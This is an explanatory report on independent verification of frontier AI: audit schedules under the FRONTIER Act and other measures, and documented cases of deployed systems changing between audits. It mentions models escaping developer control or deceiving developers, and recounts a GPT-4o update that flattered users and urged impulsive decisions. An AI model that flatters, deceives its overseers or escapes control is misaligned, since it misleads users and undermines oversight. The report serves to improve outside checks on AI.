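# Independent verification of frontier AI: how often to audit and how to detect model changes between audits

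## What independent verification organisations are and what they check

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an outside body that a government licenses or recognises to check whether AI developers control the risks of their systems. The idea applies mainly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability, built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. American bills define frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations.

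The dangers at issue are catastrophic. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, covers single incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

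The IVO model splits three jobs, now done largely by one company, among a government, an IVO and the developer. The government sets the level of safety that the developer has to reach. The IVO chooses and runs the tests, and judges whether the developer has reached that level. The developer builds the system and gives the IVO access to it.

### From regulatory markets to the bills of 2026

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, wrote a first version of the idea behind independent verification organisations in December 2019 and circulated it as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two gaps in ordinary regulation.

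One gap is technical. Legislatures cannot turn "this system must be safe" into engineering requirements fast enough, so they leave the detail to standards bodies. But under the international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, a business sets its own objectives, such as fairness, and assesses its impacts against them, so it still has to work out the engineering requirements itself.

The other gap is democratic, because when industry committees do fill in the detail, people who are not accountable to voters settle questions of value. Hadfield and Clark contrast this with the safety standards for steam boilers that the Franklin Institute, a private body, drew up in 1836. It hardly mattered who wrote those rules because everyone agreed that riverboats should not explode, but people disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for a useful AI system.

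The proposed remedy is a market in regulation. The government sets the required outcome, as a number or a principle. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome, and requires companies to hire one. The regulators compete for customers, which gives them a reason to invest in better methods, and the government audits the regulators.

All of this depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator is doing its job. In Hadfield and Clark's everyday examples this is fairly easy, since someone can count the fraudulent transactions that a bank's system lets through. But a government cannot grade a frontier-model IVO by counting catastrophes, because they are rare and the regulator has already failed by the time one happens. The government has to judge, as the IVO does, whether the developer's safeguards (the measures that block or limit dangerous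 use) look adequate to the risk. That judgement depends on the details of a particular system, which change over time.

The Institute for Law and AI, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, traces the next steps to Dean Ball, who argued for a version called "private governance", and to the nonprofit Fathom, which turned it into legislative proposals. Fathom credited Hadfield and Clark's paper when it wrote to California's working group on frontier models. In Fathom's early scheme, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described it, companies could choose to be certified and would get some legal protection in return. The first drafts of California's SB 813, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, specified this protection. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise.

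The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 dropped that bargain. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), treats an audit only as relevant evidence in such a case and does not require any developer to engage an IVO. By then, Virginia had ordered a study of the idea and Connecticut had authorised a voluntary pilot. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs compulsory for the very largest developers. Fathom has also changed its position, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) argues that participation should not be optional where the stakes are catastrophic. Optional participation makes it harder to keep findings up to date, because a developer that can leave the scheme at will has little reason to report an awkward change.

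Some critics doubt that the roles are as separate as they look. Under the FRONTIER Act, as in Hadfield and Clark's market, the developer still hires its own verifier. The Institute for Law and AI would require liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk stands to lose money if they misjudge it. The most detailed proposal so far for how frontier AI audits should work is *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight, but they cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so an IVO could depend on them in the same way. It may audit thoroughly on schedule and still be slow to reopen a favourable finding halfway through the term.

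An audit's scope also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behave. For frontier models, scope includes both what kind of check the outsider makes and how much of the system it covers.

### Evaluation, compliance audit and assessment

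People use "audit" for several activities that answer different questions.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, evaluate some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Each result applies to the version the testers had, in the set-up they used.

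A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own published safety framework. Suppose the framework requires a test, before every release, of whether the model can help with biological weapons. The auditor asks for the test records and compares their dates with the release dates. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo such an audit, with a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" and on any material deviations. Because the audit only checks a company against its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily.

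In an assessment, the IVO goes further and judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for the risk. This is its main task. Under the bill, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This judgement depends on values as much as engineering, which is one reason for a government rather than a laboratory to set the standard.

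The nearest existing example is a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models but is not a licensed IVO. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic had set out the risk of sabotage by its own models. It examined the company's reasoning about risk, whereas an evaluator would have measured the model and a compliance auditor would have checked whether the company had broken its promises. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first true frontier AI audits, though at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

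The terminology is not settled. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" for all evaluation and verification, and the Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party AI assessment" in much the same way. The bill's narrower sense is the useful one for an IVO because it separates the finding that a company kept its commitments from the finding that its system is acceptably safe, and the two are easily confused in a press release.

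The difference also affects how findings go out of date. Suppose a developer loosens the filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. Testers who repeat their evaluation of the model without the filter will get the same scores as before, since the model has not changed. A compliance auditor may find nothing wrong either, if the framework promises only "appropriate" filtering. But the assessment's conclusion may no longer hold, because it depended on how much the filter blocked. The assessment is the most informative check on catastrophic risk, but it is also the one that the widest range of changes can invalidate.

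### What a deployed system contains

The core of an AI system is its model weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns input into output. Users of a commercial product use a deployed system, which consists of the weights and everything the developer has put around them. Brundage and colleagues call it "configuration drift" when changes to these other parts make an audit outdated even though the model stays the same. The table covers the main parts they list, with illustrative changes.

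| Part | What it does | A change that could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn input into output | Further training adds a dangerous skill or weakens the habit of refusing |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything | The developer deletes an instruction to avoid some subject |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers, often by means of a second, smaller model | The developer relaxes a threshold or swaps in a different filter |
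| Routing | Decides which of several models answers a request | Some users, or all users at certain hours, reach a different model |
| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code or operate other software | A model that could only give advice can now act on it |
| Retrieval sources | Supply documents that the model reads while it answers | A new database contains hazardous technical material |
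| Memory and personalisation | Carry information about a user from one conversation to the next | A user can build up a forbidden project in harmless-looking pieces |
| Rate limits and monitoring thresholds | Cap how much one user can ask for, and alert staff to suspicious use | Large-scale misuse runs for longer before anyone looks |

An audit of the weights alone would cover only the first of the eight rows. Fathom likens testing a model in isolation to crash-testing the engine instead of the car. Such a test can overstate the risk, because strong filters and close monitoring may make a model with alarming abilities fairly safe. It can also understate the risk, because a model that refuses every harmful request in a simple chat may still do harm inside software that chains many tool calls together over hours of work.

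An auditor who sets out to test the whole system can still test a different version from the one the public uses, because developers often keep a separate copy for testing, and its settings may differ. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about the copy applies to the public system only if someone has established that the two match and will keep matching for long enough.

A developer usually has many versions of its models that the public never sees, such as research models, preview builds for partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even an accurate audit of the flagship product can therefore miss the developer's riskiest system. The FRONTIER Act tries to close this gap by extending the IVO's work to internal deployment, which is the developer's own use of its models, whether or not it ever releases them. Security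 also matters, because filters and rate limits run on the developer's computers and don't restrict someone who has stolen a copy of the weights.

### Approval on 1 March, a change on 2 March

Suppose an independent verification organisation (IVO) approves a system on 1 March. On 2 March the developer gives the model a new tool and starts routing a tenth of users to a newer version. The IVO's next report is due on 1 September, since six months is the longest gap the FRONTIER Act would allow.

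This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Developers change their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues expect that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They also found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. The approval may well still be correct on 3 March, because many changes are harmless and some make a system safer. But the customers and officials who rely on it have a finding about an earlier version of the system, and for the next 183 days they may have no way to tell whether the difference matters.

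The September report may not settle it either. If the developer withdraws the tool and restores the old routing in August, an IVO that checks only the current system will find the one it approved, and its report will not show that the system was different in the months between.

The bill would require an IVO to file an out-of-cycle report within seven days of determining that an earlier finding no longer holds. The seven days start only when the IVO makes that determination, and it has no reason to make one if it is unaware that anything has changed.

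Anyone who sets up or relies on such a scheme still needs to know how long a finding can remain valid when nobody has reported a change, which changes should end its validity early, and who would notice a change the developer did not report.

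## How often current laws and bills require audits

The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO's reports to be no more than six months apart, and would add a separate compliance audit every year. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it that day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The legislative record shows no further action up to 9 September. The bill's rules on exactly when each period starts still matter, because other drafters can copy them and anyone who writes an audit contract faces the same choices.

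### Who would need an audit

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers by how much money they take in and spend. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. Only developers in the next tier or above must have outside audits.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
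|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing assessment by an IVO |

A developer enters a tier only if it passes both tests, which the bill applies on the first of every month to the company and its affiliates combined. This leaves a gap for companies that spend heavily but sell little. A lab that spent $20 billion on AI and earned $4 billion over three years would need only the compliance audit. If it kept its models for its own research and earned less than $50 million, it would need no outside audit, however capable the models were. The IVO's work is supposed to cover internal deployment, but a company that deploys its models only internally might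 never earn enough to need an IVO.

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme. The official could not close this gap alone, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

### The regular cycle

A large developer must retain an auditor within a year of the bill's enactment, or within 90 days of reaching the tier if that is later, and again every year after that. The auditor need not be a licensed IVO. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Read literally, it would allow a developer to retain an auditor each January but receive one report in March and the next 20 months later, in November of the following year.

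For very large developers, the six-month deadline applies to the report itself. Within that limit, section 5(f) leaves the frequency to the IVO's "professional judgment", but the IVO must consider how severe the catastrophic risks are and how they are evolving. An IVO could therefore report every month while a developer was releasing new models quickly. The Under Secretary could also require shorter intervals, since the IVO's choice has to be consistent with the regulations.

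In practice, six months may well become the usual interval. The developer pays the IVO and has to respond to every report, so an IVO that reported every two months would be more expensive and more troublesome to hire. If the Under Secretary wants frequent reports during periods of rapid change, requiring them by regulation would be safer than relying on each IVO to volunteer them.

Under the bill, the IVO is meant to keep working between reports. The bill calls for "ongoing assessment" and gives the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted records, staff and systems. It also refers to "ongoing monitoring" but doesn't specify what the IVO must monitor or how often. An IVO could argue that it was complying whether it requested deployment records weekly or twice a year. Each report must state the period it covers and the materials the IVO reviewed, so an official could tell whether the IVO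 had examined the months between reports or only the system as it stood in the final week.

The IVO sends each scheduled report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done, or will do, about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30, the developer must file a full response with the Under Secretary and publish a summary along with a redacted copy of the report. The findings may be a month old by the time the public can read them, and the tests behind them will be older.

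The first of these reports could arrive more than two years after the bill becomes law. Suppose it were enacted on 1 January 2027. The Under Secretary would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules, but would have no deadline for granting the first licence. If that licence were granted on 1 October 2027, and the new IVO could take on a client, the very large developers would have until 1 October 2028 to retain an IVO. The first report might then arrive as late as 1 April 2029.

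### When a finding stops being true

Under section 5(i) of the FRONTIER Act, the IVO must file a supplemental report between scheduled reports if its earlier findings no longer hold. The bill requires this when new information, newly discovered capabilities or a material change to the model leads the IVO to decide that the developer no longer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, or that the corrections the IVO last recommended would no longer be enough.

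The IVO also has to file one if a statement in the developer's response to an earlier report is no longer accurate. Suppose a developer promised in April that human reviewers would check every flagged conversation about biology, then replaced the reviewers with a model in June. The IVO would have to report this even if it had not yet worked out whether the risk had become unacceptable. Specific written promises are therefore useful to an IVO, because showing that a promise no longer holds is much easier than showing that a risk has grown too large.

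The deadlines are short once an IVO decides that its approval no longer holds. Suppose an IVO approves a system on 1 March, and on 2 March the developer adds a tool and starts sending some users to a newer model. On 10 June an outside researcher publishes an example of the model misusing the tool. The IVO asks for the records, runs its own tests and decides on 20 June that its approval no longer holds. The table gives the latest date for each later step, assuming everyone takes all the time allowed and each document arrives on the day it is sent.

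| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| IVO determines that its earlier finding no longer holds | No limit | 20 June in this example |
| IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer | 7 days from the determination | 27 June |
| Developer tells the IVO what corrections it has made or plans | 7 days from receiving the report | 4 July |
| IVO gives its opinion on whether they are adequate | 7 days from receiving the developer's reply | 11 July |
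| Developer files its response and the IVO's opinion with the Under Secretary | 21 days from receiving the report | 18 July |

The government receives the IVO's report within a week of the determination and the complete file within 28 days. By then, 138 days have passed since the change, and no deadline applied to anyone in this sequence for the first 110. If the IVO had learned of the change on 2 March and taken a week to reach the same conclusion, the file would have been complete by 6 April. Learning of the change a month earlier would save more time than cutting each seven-day step to three days.

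The bill also sets no limit on how long the IVO may investigate before it makes a determination. An IVO with strong suspicions on 10 June could still be running tests in August without missing a deadline.

The bill is stricter with developers. A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it happened. The same test would suit IVOs. An IVO would have to send a short warning once it had good grounds for doubt, and could finish its analysis afterwards.

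An IVO might also put off a determination to protect its own licence. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails, or has failed, to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO has a defence if it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer did not carry them out. In the example, even if the developer removed the tool as soon as the IVO objected, the system would still have fallen short from March to June because of a change that nobody had told the IVO about. Read literally, the defence does not cover that case, so an IVO that promptly reported the lapse would be documenting grounds for losing its licence. The Under Secretary could fix this in the regulations by protecting an IVO that reports a developer's unannounced change soon after finding it.

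The licence is also an IVO's main reason to be on time. A developer that misses one of these deadlines risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per day late. The bill sets no such penalty for an IVO, and it shields licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

### What happens in an emergency

If the IVO determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. In the example, the referral is due by 23 June, four days before the out-of-cycle report.

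The Secretary can then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step when the danger is too imminent. A provisional order takes effect when the Secretary serves it on the developer and lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable.

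Without such an order, the out-of-cycle procedure does not itself require the developer to take anything offline. The developer has to describe the corrections it has made "or intends to take", but the bill sets no deadline for making them. The Under Secretary could write regulations that make some corrections mandatory. Without such regulations, the new tool in the example could lawfully stay in use throughout the exchange of letters.

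Customers, too, might not learn that the IVO has withdrawn its finding, because the developer must publish scheduled reports but not out-of-cycle ones. State attorneys general can sign up to receive out-of-cycle reports, but the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary from freedom of information requests. The favourable report of 1 March could stay on the developer's website, uncorrected, until the developer publishes the September report, which it must do by 1 October. This is a serious flaw for anyone who relies on the published finding. A one-line public notice of the withdrawal would largely fix it and would not need to reveal how the safeguard failed.

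### Assessments on the regulator's demand

Under section 5(h), the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, whatever schedule the IVO has chosen. The assessment may be used to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer has made the corrections, or investigate a significant change in risk. The bill's examples of such a change are a critical safety incident and a substantial modification, meaning a change in deployment large enough to need a new risk assessment.

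The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an assessment after a substantial modification but does not require it. If the Under Secretary doesn't order one, the next IVO report is still due on its usual date. The bill also sets no deadline for completing an assessment once it is ordered.

The Under Secretary would at least have several ways to learn that one was needed:

- A developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model.
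- It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.
- Large developers have to send a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, unless they agree on a different schedule.

The developer must write quarterly summaries, which is twice as often as an IVO has to report, and these cover models that the public never sees. But the developer sends them to the government, and the bill does not require it to notify the IVO of any change. An IVO could use its right of access to request each summary and incident report when the developer sends it, and would be wise to make this a standing request on the first day.

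### How other measures compare

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan dated 2 June. States, the European Union and the White House have taken their own approaches. The table compares their timing rules.

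| Measure | Who is covered | Interval and triggers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Large and very large developers | Once a year | House bill, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Very large developers | The IVO chooses, up to six months; sooner if a finding fails or the regulator orders it | House bill, in committee |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers, defined by annual revenue above $50 million | Reportedly every six months | Discussion draft |
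| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Once a year | State measure |
| California SB 813 | Developers that choose to engage an IVO | None for a developer that stays out | Signed in September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Volunteers | None that a developer has to accept | Authorised by the state |
| Virginia study | No developers | None | Ordered by the state |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign its safety chapter | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions; also before the release of a material change | Voluntary, linked to a binding law |
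| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | No interval; each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Voluntary |

### From the June draft to the July bill

Under the June draft, a licensed IVO would check in a single review whether a developer had followed the law and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The July bill splits this review into an annual compliance audit, which any competent third party can perform, and an assessment, which only an IVO can perform. The draft reportedly fixed the interval between reviews at six months, while the bill lets the IVO choose how often to conduct its assessment, with a maximum gap of six months.

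The split also exempted many companies from review by an IVO. The draft classifies developers only by their revenue in the previous calendar year, which must exceed $50 million for a frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. Under the July bill, a company that earned $600 million a year would have $1.8 billion over 36 months, far below the $5 billion needed for the top tier. If it had spent $1 billion on AI, it would face the annual compliance audit, but no outsider would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough for the risk.

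The June draft and the July bill define a critical safety incident differently, which affects how soon the government learns of a problem. The draft includes "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures." The bill replaces that phrase with harm that has resulted from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Suppose a developer discovers that its filter for dangerous biology questions has been switched off for three weeks, and knows of no harm. This would count as an incident under the draft but probably not under the bill, so the bill's 72-hour deadline would not apply and the Under Secretary might never consider an ad hoc assessment. The June wording is better for keeping findings current, because a failed safeguard is the sort of event that makes an assessment out of date.

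### The states

Illinois SB 315 sets a fixed annual interval for audits, so a change made just after one audit could go unexamined for most of a year unless something else prompted a check. That may be acceptable for a compliance audit, which reviews what a company did and can find a missed test months later. It works less well for an assessment, which is meant to determine whether the safeguards are adequate now.

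California's SB 813 doesn't require developers to engage an IVO, so it cannot hold them to an audit schedule. A related California bill, AB 1405, began in 2025 as a bill to register AI auditors with the state. It covers who may audit and how auditors must behave, but not how often audits take place. Connecticut's pilot is also voluntary, but it could produce a record of how often a finding had changed by the IVO's next audit. Virginia's study could collect the same figures from other industries.

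If passed, Section 9 of the federal FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits and independent verification. The ban would probably cover state laws that require annual audits. Voluntary schemes like those in California and Connecticut are more likely to survive because they do not oblige developers to do anything. States would have little room to require audits more often than the federal schedule does, except when buying AI systems for their own use, which the bill leaves to them.

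### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a company that signs the code writes a Model Report for each of its most advanced models and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model's most serious risks and explains why the company considers them acceptable.

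The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think this explanation is no longer valid. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models on the market, the company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip that update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one the company has already shown to be acceptable.

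The duty to update begins at a different point under these rules than under the FRONTIER Act's out-of-cycle procedure. If a company deliberately makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. In the March example, the developer would have had to do this before 2 March if the new tool materially changed what the model could do. A "reasonable grounds" test also allows less delay than waiting for a formal determination.

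The Code's weakness is that the developer does nearly all of the judging. It decides whether a change is material and writes the report, although the Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model in many cases. An IVO's report every six months is therefore a stronger check than the developer's own six-month update. A scheme could reasonably combine the EU's rule that the developer reassesses before a material release with the American bill's rule that an IVO reports at least twice a year.

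### The White House accord

The six companies in the table signed an agreement with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives its formal title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls and to have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports.

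That assessment is closer to a compliance audit than to verification by an IVO, because the company chooses the controls and no government body licenses the auditor or decides how much risk is acceptable.

The dates came later, from a meeting on 3 December between the companies and the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement that each company will form an internal team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Each company will also announce by then how it will implement its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

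An auditor hired on 31 December may have no minimum standards to check against for another month. The board committee may hold its first review on the day the standards take effect, before the auditor has had time to test anything. In January the committee can confirm that a company has set up its controls, but it will have little evidence about whether they work.

The accord does not specify how often audits must be repeated. "Monitor" suggests continuing work, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and none of the December commitments includes an interval for repeat audits. Legislation is unlikely to set one soon. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time", but Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an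 impasse. For the audits these six companies have promised, the interval will depend on each company's contract with its auditor.

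## What changes in a model between two audits

The length of time between audits matters because developers change their systems during it. Several developers have published accounts of changes that went wrong, with dates, causes and reasons why their own tests missed the problem. Most of these accounts concern flattery or bad code, which are far from catastrophic, but they are good evidence of how a system comes to differ from the version an auditor saw and of who finds out first.

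### New weights under the same name

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to newly trained weights for GPT-4o, then the default model, without changing the model's name. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to make impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on 25 April and could see by Sunday 27 April that the model was behaving badly. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the rollback followed widespread complaints from users.

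OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. An auditor who reviewed the changes one at a time might well have passed them all.

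The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and users in a small trial liked it, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. The company did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users noticed within days that ChatGPT's manner had changed, but they had no way to tell whether the cause was new weights, a new prompt or something else.

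In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but OpenAI withdrew it because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Outsiders cannot count these flags.

Developers now announce many such replacements. In June 2026 OpenAI updated the version behind `chat-latest`, a name that always points to the current everyday ChatGPT model (OpenAI, *Changelog*, 2026). Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a switch Google (2026) made eight weeks after releasing the older model. Customers who don't read the release notes may not realise that the model has changed.

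One name can also cover several models at once. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's 29 October notice of an update to make GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. The update applied to free users, Go subscribers and people who had not signed in. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when a subscriber reaches a usage limit. An IVO that tested through a Pro account would have found no change until it had sent enough messages to reach the limit.

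### System prompts and settings

A system prompt is much quicker to change than a model's weights. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The AI Incident Database preserves xAI's statement that the edit was unauthorised. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates the statement to 16 May, two days after the edit and after users had noticed.

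Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February. If Engadget's account is right, a duty to report changes to an IVO would not have helped at 3:15 a.m., because the people responsible for reporting did not know about the edit.

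xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. An outsider can then spot a changed instruction, provided that the published prompt is the one Grok is using. But the prompt is only one part of the system. On 7 July 2025, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, xAI updated code that feeds into Grok, and the bot posted antisemitic replies for 16 hours, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) recounts.

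xAI apologized and blamed "deprecated code" that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix the bot's politics through the system prompt, and he blamed the underlying model. Outsiders could see the replies immediately but could not work out how much each part of the system had contributed.

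A harmless-looking instruction can also change what a model can do. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code, its coding agent, to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop on two models. It removed the instruction on 20 April, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A reviewer checking prompt changes for anything related to safety would probably have skipped that instruction.

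According to the same account, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium on 4 March 2026. It told users through a notice in the product and reversed the change on 7 April after they objected. It then raised the default for its newest model, Opus 4.7, above the old level. Longer thinking generally gives better results, so an IVO that tested Claude Code at its default setting in March would have underestimated the system users had by late April.

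OpenAI made a similar change by accident. On 10 January 2026, when it shortened the thinking time for two of ChatGPT's settings, it also shortened a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later. An outsider could have timed the answers and noticed they were arriving sooner, but could not have told from the timing alone whether OpenAI had changed the setting or was running the model on faster machines.

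### Faults in running the model

A model's answers can change even when nobody has decided to change the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that occurred in August and September 2025 in the infrastructure that runs Claude.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August misrouted many more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

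On 25 August a misconfiguration began putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. At about the same time, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks the next word and removed a workaround from December 2024 because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the software that translates the code for Google's chips. Without the workaround, the system sometimes dropped the most probable word.

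Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and deployed most of the fixes between 2 and 16 September. Its tests had missed the faults partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. An outsider would also have struggled to detect the faults, because in mid-August 100 randomly chosen requests had a 45% chance of all going to the right servers. Follow-up messages tended to stay on the same server, so a long conversation might have been entirely normal or repeatedly affected.

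On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning at every later turn too, so the model kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Code reviews and several kinds of automated test missed the bug. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

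Anthropic's staff were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. An IVO with access only to the internal version could easily have missed it for the same reason. A short audit of the public version could also have missed it, unless someone left a session idle for an hour and then resumed it. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

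Outsiders collected serious evidence that Claude Code had got worse. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls, according to *Mystery solved* (2026). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that complaints had gone on for six weeks by the time Anthropic explained the causes in late April. An outsider with enough logs can show that a system has got worse, but Anthropic needed its own records to trace the three overlapping causes.

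### Safeguards and routing

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with publicly announced safeguards that send queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Smol AI reports that Anthropic later relaunched Fable 5 with updated cybersecurity safeguards. A tester who asks Fable 5 how to break into a server and gets a weak answer may have measured Opus 4.8, and the same question may reach a different model after the next update.

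Anthropic's API, through which other companies' software uses the model, labels refusals with categories such as "bio". An outsider could send the same questions every week and count the refusals in each category. A fall in the count would suggest that Anthropic had loosened the filter, but it could also mean that Anthropic had stopped it from blocking harmless questions.

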